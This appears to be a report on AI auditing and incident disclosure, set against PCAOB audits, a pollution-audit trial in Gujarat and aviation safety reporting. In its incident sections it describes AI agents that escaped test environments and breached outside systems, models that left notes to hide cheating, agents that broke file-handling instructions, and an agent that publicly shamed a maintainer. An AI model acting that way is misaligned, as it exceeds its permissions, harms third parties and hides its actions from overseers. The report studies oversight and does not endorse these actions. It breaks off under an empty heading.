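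A client's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, can ask the audit firm about the PCAOB's secret criticisms of it, and the PCAOB allows the firm to discuss them. Ordinary shareholders have no such opportunity, so they can know less about the auditor than the directors do. An AI developer might likewise show an unpublished audit to a bank considering a large contract, but not to smaller customers.

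Publication may have more serious consequences for smaller firms. Udeh (2017), in *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports*, examined 158 sets of criticisms published from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of deficiencies affected whether firms inspected every three years gave up their PCAOB registration, which they need to audit public companies.

None of these researchers could compare the PCAOB's system with one that published every criticism immediately. Their results suggest that the threat of publication can encourage repairs, but they don't show that a year of secrecy is better than immediate disclosure. A year may also be too long for AI, because a developer might replace a model before the deadline expired. The two models in AISI's 40-fold comparison of safeguards were released only six months apart.

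### When the results suddenly improve

The PCAOB's latest inspection results show how little a published score can reveal if the process behind it is secret. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC was 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37 to 5 per cent in two years.

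The firms may have improved, as they had in the previous year. But under the second Trump administration, the SEC has also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can ask the Board to change it. They can also ask the SEC to review the findings before publication. The article's author suspects that the Board or the SEC removed some findings this year, but admits this is speculation. The Act keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so the PCAOB might be unable to dispel the suspicion even if it were false.

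The same problem could arise with AI audits. If the failure rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent after auditors agreed to let developers comment on drafts, readers would need to know how many findings had changed between the draft and the final version. An auditor could publish that number without revealing trade secrets.

### The experiment in Gujarat

PCAOB inspections check auditors whose clients pay them, but they do not remove any incentive those auditors may have to please their clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a way to remove this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have environmental audits, and its pollution regulator was supposed to use the results to penalise plants that broke the rules.

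Under the standard system, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. An auditor that reported high pollution could lose the client. The market price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Many reports contained figures just below the legal limit.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat areas. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four features:

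- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of audit visits.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers compared the auditors' figures with independent measurements at both groups of plants. Under the old system, auditors systematically underreported emissions. The journal version, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it.

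Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, an independent survey found that their pollution was about 0.2 standard deviations lower, a modest reduction compared with the usual variation between plants. This matters because honest reports would have achieved little if plants had ignored them.

A second part of the experiment increased government inspections from about two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

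### Why the auditors became more truthful

When auditors are assigned at random and paid centrally, they cannot win or lose clients by what they report. A plant could still offer a bribe, which would always be profitable for the auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Suppose instead that independent staff repeat 20 per cent of visits, and that a repeat measurement always exposes a false reading. An auditor that accepts 10 to falsify a reading then has a one-in-five chance of losing whatever it values, such as future work. If it has more than 50 to lose, its expected loss is greater than the bribe, because a fifth of 50 is 10.

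The experiment tested all these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But auditors in the same industry became much more truthful within two years, which is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects their honesty.

The experiment did not test what would happen if some plants' results also appeared in newspapers. In both groups, the audits were meant for the regulator. Auditors became more truthful without any change in what the public could see, so that improvement did not require public naming. Naming might still have put further pressure on the plants, or made them try harder to corrupt the auditors.

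AI audits differ from Gujarat's audits in other ways. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a similar number, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. AI evaluators also face a different conflict of interest. METR depends on developers for access rather than money, so paying it centrally would change little. Only a rule that prevented companies from choosing their evaluators would address this dependence.

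### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

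Each of these developers must hire a third party every year for an independent audit. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer complied and include recommendations. This is an audit in the strict sense because it uses a stated standard.

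However, the developer writes much of that standard itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects the framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model's hacking skills before employees use it. If the auditor finds that the developer skipped the test twice, the developer has clearly failed to follow its framework. If the developer had promised to test models only "where appropriate", the auditor might have found nothing wrong.

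The developer also chooses the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor must be independent, which limits the choice, but one that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. The Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and losing a large customer could cost far more.

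The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit, so the public will know which company it concerns. But a summary can be as uninformative as a redacted report. If the developer reported only that the auditor had found "some areas for improvement", customers could not tell whether it had skipped a test or misfiled a form. A summary that listed every failure to comply would be much more useful, even without the technical details.

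### Registering auditors in California and evaluating models in Europe

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by registered auditors. Like the PCAOB's reports, the register would make auditors' identities public. It could help a developer or regulator avoid an auditor with a bad record, but would not by itself reveal what an auditor had found at a particular company. Registration also would not test an auditor's accuracy the way repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

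The EU's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators examine their most capable models, with some exceptions. The company chooses the evaluators and describes its risk assessment to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. The public may receive a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its security.

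The Code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but is vague about what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they receive substantial information about the model and can see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they have full access to those workings and can retrain the model to see what it can do.

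Even an honest evaluator may miss a dangerous ability and report finding none if it has too little time or access to information. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A published report should therefore also state how long the evaluator had, because readers may otherwise be too reassured by the result of a brief test.

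### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves.

| Level | What the audit offers | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Yes, it is the best of current practice |
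| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions and wider coverage of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The scale measures how thoroughly an auditor checked the company, regardless of how much the auditor published. An auditor could publish one sentence about an AAL-4 audit or everything from an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. If the public version stated the level, readers could at least tell whether the auditor had checked the company's claims or largely accepted them.

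The proposals are also meant to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They include standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A proposed body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest that such a body would need protection from political pressure.

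### What AVERI's pilot disclosed

Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a research organisation that supported the Illinois bill. In August 2026, AVERI published an account of a pilot with Google in which it tested Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for harmful answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the pilot.

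Google did not want to hand over its model, and AVERI did not want Google to see its test questions. Evaluators usually send their questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them and train its next model to answer them. Google and AVERI instead used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. Both sides first approved the software that would run there. Google then supplied the encrypted model and AVERI the encrypted questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

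AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's software and relied on Google's own services to confirm that the enclave was genuine. The model was also small enough to run on a single processor, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the largest models.

AVERI gave Google its results in a confidential report, and the public saw no safety score. Readers learned the company, the model and the method, but not how the model performed, which is the reverse of a report that publishes a finding without naming the company. Withholding the results was reasonable in a pilot meant to test the method. If routine audits did the same, customers would know that someone had checked Gemini but not whether it had passed.

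AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses money from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. When someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for the pilot, Brundage said no and raised two ways to fund audits on a larger scale: companies could pay into a common fund, or they could pay for an audit but not select the auditor. The Gujarat experiment also used a central fund and stopped plants from choosing their auditors. But the money was raised for the study, not collected from the plants, so the experiment did not test how well either idea works when the audited companies pay. AI audits could also have repeat checks like Gujarat's. A second auditor could rerun a random sample of tests in the same kind of enclave, and neither auditor would have to show the company its questions.

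## How does the public learn which AI company was behind an incident?

An auditor knows from the start which company it is examining, but the victim of an AI incident may not know whose system was involved, or even that anything has happened. In 2026 the public learned the developer's name in four major cases, each time in a different way.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victims | Developer's name made public |
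|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Late July | Date not given | 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |

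### Hugging Face reports an unknown attacker

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by autonomous AI agents that reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or one that anybody could download.

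OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate unexpected behaviour by its agents, and at first they saw no connection with the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its response to the attack, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

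Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, reports that OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the attack. If OpenAI's account is right, it spent nearly all of that time unaware of what its agents had done. But on 27 June a monitoring tool had already flagged unusual activity by agents taking the same cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

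Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not say who was behind it. OpenAI had records that could be used to identify the attacker, but did not at first know that they concerned Hugging Face. Each company needed evidence from the other. Hugging Face's public announcement gave OpenAI a reason to get in touch before OpenAI suspected its own agents.

The July announcement also included a finding about a different company's models, without naming the company or the models. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with "frontier models behind commercial APIs", meaning models it could use only through their developers' online services. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. About a week later, Tom's Hardware identified the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model.

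OpenAI withheld some names too. Its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's software, but OpenAI did not name the vendor on 21 July, Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. OpenAI identified the vendor as JFrog in its technical report in August. That report refers to another affected company only as "Organization 1". The agents had used an account belonging to one of Organization 1's customers, and OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to the company.

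Even with both main companies named, basic facts took time to emerge. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither had given the exact date of the attack. The outside analysis that METR and Redwood Research published on 26 August covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine (Fortune, 2026). Readers had to rely on OpenAI for information about the agents' behaviour in May and June. The company later disclosed that in May its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for distributing software.

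### Anthropic looks through its records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found signs that models had reached the internet, and suspended all the tests that same day. By 24 July it had identified three breaches, the earliest from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and its testing partner on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

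Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 test runs, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic introduces the victims only as "three different organizations" and encourages other developers to review their records. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. If Anthropic had waited for victims to complain, it would probably have learned of one breach at most.

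Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking, but by then the records of the April breach had existed for about three months. A company can publish every incident it knows about and still leave many out because it hasn't searched for them.

### Google confirms a press report

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, set up the environment in which Anthropic's breaches occurred. It was also involved in an incident that Meta disclosed, and in May tests of Google's Gemini in which the model entered the systems of three real companies. Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July. Google said it notified the three companies and federal authorities, but it did not tell the public, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

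The public found out in September because the Wall Street Journal asked Google about the breaches. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the Journal's account. Google had known about the breaches for about seven weeks by then.

Google said it had stayed silent because the breaches caused no damage and the model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems. Because the model stopped, Google did not regard the events as misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against people's intentions), according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google compared the events to a bug bounty, an arrangement in which outside researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the affected organisation.

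The comparison with bug bounties has some merit, since the three companies could fix their weaknesses once Google had told them. But companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to look for flaws and set the rules for doing so, while these three had not agreed to take part in a test of Gemini. Other developers using Irregular also had an interest in knowing that its test environments had let models reach the internet.

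Google has not named the victims or the version of Gemini involved, although it said the model was not its latest. Withholding victims' names can protect them from embarrassment and from attackers who might look for similar weaknesses. But it also prevents a victim's customers from asking about their data, and journalists from asking the victim whether it agrees that there was no damage. Readers therefore know that Google was the developer responsible, but they have to rely on Google's account for most of what happened.

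### Australia learns of a breach by email

Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed earlier tests and training runs, and by 12 August it had recorded the Medicare breach internally.

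OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff had documented it. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

Services Australia checks that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff began checking the weakness on Monday, 14 September, and reported it to Australia's cybersecurity authorities the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for further details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws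 on the Guardian's reporting.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to reporters in New York after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that Albanese complained in particular about how long OpenAI had taken to notify the government. He also named the agency responsible for the portal, and officials identified three other public bodies whose systems the agent might have reached. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

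The emails also show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government released the emails on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Without her request, the public would have known that OpenAI was slow to report the breach, but would have known much less about how slowly the message moved through the government.

### What each route tends to miss

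The route by which a name becomes public affects which incidents people hear about.

| Route | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | Anthropic's three breaches | Incidents the company did not detect or thought too minor to publish |
| Victim | Hugging Face's announcement | Intrusions that nobody noticed, and often the developer's name |
| Press | The Wall Street Journal's questions to Google | Incidents that no source mentions to a journalist |
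| Employee | OpenAI's procedure for flagging cases | Incidents employees do not know about or fear to raise |
| Government | Albanese's announcement | Incidents that nobody reports to officials and that they have no reason to investigate |

Self-disclosure has produced more public detail than the other routes, partly because the developer has the fullest records. But the company decides what counts as an incident and how to describe it. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said none of these actions was a breach, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged incidents to investigators that it had not published, which suggests how much a company can leave out.

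No employee is known to have named the developer first in any of the four cases in the table of dates. Employees may still have helped journalists, who do not always disclose their sources. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a formal procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case for review by its safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation.

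OpenAI's procedure would probably not have set a fixed deadline for the Medicare case, because OpenAI says complex cases involving third parties will generally go on a slower track, which has no stated time limit. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision remains with the company. State whistleblower laws may let the employee go to the authorities instead.

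OpenAI disclosed six incidents when it announced the procedure. In one, models had left instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating. In another, agents had put a workbook on public file-hosting services although their instructions allowed only local files. The earliest incident occurred the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it. No victim had come forward in any of the six, and people outside OpenAI probably could not have discovered most of them.

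A press report can force a company to confirm something it wanted to keep private, as happened with Google. But journalists often rely on anonymous sources, so readers learn the company's name but not who supplied the information or what interest that person might have. A government can demand records, but a minister may delay an announcement while officials prepare their response.

These routes can reinforce one another. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise its role, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic had notified its testing partner by 27 July, around the time Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches. Anthropic's notice may have led Irregular to check its other tests, though none of the companies has said so. An account that didn't name OpenAI might have prompted the same checks if it had described the problem clearly. But because OpenAI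 was named, people could question the account more easily, and every developer learned that one of its closest rivals had lost control of its agents during an ordinary test.

### How public databases record names

Several searchable public databases record AI incidents. The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the "alleged" developer of a system and its "alleged" deployer, the person or organisation that put it to use. AIAAIC, an independent collection of AI incidents and controversies, also distinguishes developers from deployers.

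The AI Incident Database's label "alleged" lets its editors record a company's name before a court or regulator has established responsibility. The database uses the same label when a company has admitted its role, so a reader who sees "alleged developer: Anthropic" has to open the linked reports to find out whether the name came from Anthropic, an anonymous source or a customer's complaint.

Even separate fields for developer and deployer may not be enough to show each company's role. In the tests involving Irregular, the developers had built the models, and Irregular had set up the environment that let the models reach the internet. Listing Anthropic as both developer and deployer would hide Irregular's role. Listing only Irregular as deployer might lead readers to assume that Anthropic, which had commissioned the tests, had nothing to do with them.

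The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is another database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry on the three breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), names Anthropic in the title. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments but does not mention Irregular. The entry also explains why the monitor treats the event as an incident or a hazard. The OECD warns that entries do not represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries, so naming a company in an entry is not an OECD finding against it.

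The size of an incident database is a poor guide to how complete it is. Kolt and colleagues gave a figure of more than 2,000 for the AI Incident Database in 2024, but that is a count of reports, not incidents. A widely covered accident may have dozens of reports, and incidents that no newspaper noticed have none.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that incident databases rely heavily, and in some cases entirely, on the news. This favours events that are new, emotionally striking or clearly harmful. Reports can also take days, weeks or months to reach a database. A database that relied on news could not have listed the May breaches by Gemini until September, and it still could not name the victims.

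### The study of 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, tried to avoid this dependence on news by collecting screenshots and shared links in which people showed what an AI system had done. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the system's developers or users. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which might be covert or misaligned without being both. An agent that openly ignores an instruction could count, so not all of the 698 cases they found are full scheming.

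The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI along with words suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock. Each post had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They reduced the results in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first check by an AI model | 183,420 |
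| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming-related behaviour | 895 |
| Incidents left after merging duplicate reports and removing experiments | 698 |

The researchers designed the first check to keep doubtful posts. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for the scoring and told it to be conservative, for example by treating a behaviour as an ordinary error when in doubt. To test the scoring, two experts and nine AI models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their combined judgement. This is encouraging, but 52 posts is a small sample for judging a system that then sorted more than 180,000. Anthropic makes Opus 4.6, and its products were among those that appeared in the posts, so a check by an unrelated judge would have been useful. The researchers did try averaging Opus 4.6's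 scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which agreed slightly less well with the experts.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum. A score of 5 meant that the evidence made a scheming-related explanation more likely than an ordinary one, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor, or the source doubtful. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 began when an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintained the software, rejected the change, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. The public learned about the case without an announcement from an AI company. Shambaugh wrote about it, and the agent's owner later shared the agent's instructions, which had not explicitly told it to behave that way.

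The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first check rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so growth in general talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't explain the whole rise. But the study does not measure how much work people gave to AI agents. If agents did five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, incidents could have risen almost fivefold without any agent becoming less reliable.

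The posts also do not represent everyone who uses AI. A user has to notice the behaviour, find it interesting, save the evidence and post it on X. Software developers probably do this more often than hospital staff, who may not be allowed to publish what appears on their screens. The researchers could not rule out doctored screenshots or misleading descriptions, and they could have counted one event twice or combined two separate ones when merging duplicates. They compare their data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators cannot verify every report, but they can use an unusual number of similar ones to decide where to investigate.

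The researchers removed posters' usernames, but the posts often identified the AI product. Even so, readers cannot tell from the study which developer has the worst record, because the products with the most users on X would tend to have the most incidents.

### Tens of thousands of cases under review

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, according to unnamed sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The sources expected the total to grow. The incidents included attempts to bypass safeguards, escape test environments and take over websites. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

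The 698 public cases and the total in the tens of thousands are counts of different things, and neither is a sample of the other. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the public cases are only a small fraction of the problem.

| | Transcript study | Cases under internal review |
|---|---|---|
| Who first noticed the behaviour | Mostly users who posted on X | Companies and security researchers |
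| Setting | Real use, with experiments removed as far as possible | Internal tests and real use |
| Period | 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | "Recent months" before late September 2026 |
| Threshold | At least 5 out of 9 on a published scale | Steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic |
| Failed attempts | Included if the post contained enough evidence | Included |
| Duplicates | Merged | No published rule |
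| Evidence open to outsiders | Method published and original posts public | Only the cases that somebody has disclosed |

Subtracting 698 from the internal total would not give the number of incidents that companies are hiding, because each count can include cases the other misses. If an agent deletes a customer's files and the customer posts a screenshot, the case could appear among the 698 even if the developer never hears about it. If an agent tries to escape from a company's private test and fails, the company may add the case to its internal review, but nobody outside will have anything to post.

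Companies deliberately create many of the situations in the internal total. In red-teaming, for example, testers try to make a model misbehave so that the company can find and correct the problem. Anthropic reported that in one set of experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete the task without escaping its test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 cases, and a more careful company that ran two million would record 30,000, even if its model was no worse.

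Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the number of runs behind the total in Mills's article. How the total divides between the two companies, or between successful and failed attempts, is also not public. In its July review, Anthropic looked for models that had reached real systems without permission, and found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs. The number might have been far higher under a broader definition that counted every attempt in the same transcripts to get around a restriction.

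## Do confidential reporting systems work in aviation and nuclear power?

Companies have an incentive to keep AI incidents private because disclosure can bring penalties, lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation and nuclear power faced the same problem decades ago and set up confidential reporting channels, which designers of AI reporting systems now cite as models. Aviation's best-known channel mainly protects individual workers who admit mistakes, while the American nuclear industry's channel protects companies.

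### How a pilot reports a mistake

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes flying into a corner of controlled airspace in California. A controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing dangerous happened, but he reported the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

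AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which showed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same high ground a few weeks earlier, but their warning never reached the pilots who crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the body that could punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. ASRS opened in 1976.

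Anyone can send a report, but most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and other aviation workers, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's safety bulletin. A strip at the top of the form identifies the sender. NASA removes the strip, stamps it with the date and posts it back as proof of filing. Its analysts may call the sender with questions. They then remove names and remove or generalise dates and times, as NASA's *UAS Safety* explains to drone operators. They also remove company names. The edited reports go into a public database.

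The sender gets two kinds of protection. A federal regulation, which NASA (2021) quotes, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA had learned of Accascina's mistake from the controller instead, it could still have found that he had broken the rules, but it would have waived the penalty if he met certain conditions. NASA says the violation must be inadvertent, the person must not have been found guilty of another in the previous five years, and they must have filed the report within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The FAA (2021) says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

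### Why accidents are different

ASRS does not protect people who report accidents or crimes. NASA forwards such reports to the responsible agencies with the sender's name attached. Under FAA rules in force until 2021, accident reports went to both the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and other serious events.

The NTSB names the companies involved. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight in January 2024, for example, the NTSB named the airline and concluded that the manufacturer, Boeing, had failed to train and supervise its factory workers adequately. Airlines and manufacturers can contribute evidence to an investigation, but they don't write its conclusions.

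The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a weak precedent for hiding an AI company's name after a serious incident. NASA removes airlines' names from reports partly because the airline, route and date together could identify the pilot. The waiver of penalties covers the person who made the mistake. An airline that wants leniency for its own violations must use a separate FAA programme, which requires it to tell the regulator what happened, stop the violation and agree to a lasting fix.

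OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took real credentials. In aviation terms, this was closer to an accident than a near miss, but no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated it. METR and Redwood Research examined it at OpenAI's request and within limits OpenAI set.

### Do more reports mean fewer accidents?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has been very successful at attracting reports. It received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total.

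In 2000 the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association said on national television that controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment and press coverage. Parliament changed the law the following year. Controllers now had to report such events, but they could not be punished for what they reported within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to breach the confidentiality of a report. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network.

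Nearly all of the 65-fold increase in Danish reports must have come from people reporting a larger share of incidents, since flying in Denmark did not become 65 times more dangerous in a year. But Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time as it made reports confidential and removed the penalties, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed.

Report counts can't show whether flying became safer. Suppose aircraft come too close together 200 times in one year and controllers report 15 of the cases. The next year, controllers report 150. If 160 cases occurred that year, the total fell by a fifth, but if 250 occurred, it rose by a quarter. NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and that these might be over half of all such events or only a small fraction.

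Airline crashes are much harder to hide than near misses, so accident figures are a better test. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become much rarer since 1976. But in the same period airlines installed equipment that warns pilots about high ground and nearby aircraft, and engines and training improved. ASRS probably helped by revealing hazards that engineers and trainers could then address, but nobody can say how many accidents it prevented.

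A report also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that records already showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there. The authorities had this data but had not closed the helicopter route.

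### How nuclear operators judge one another

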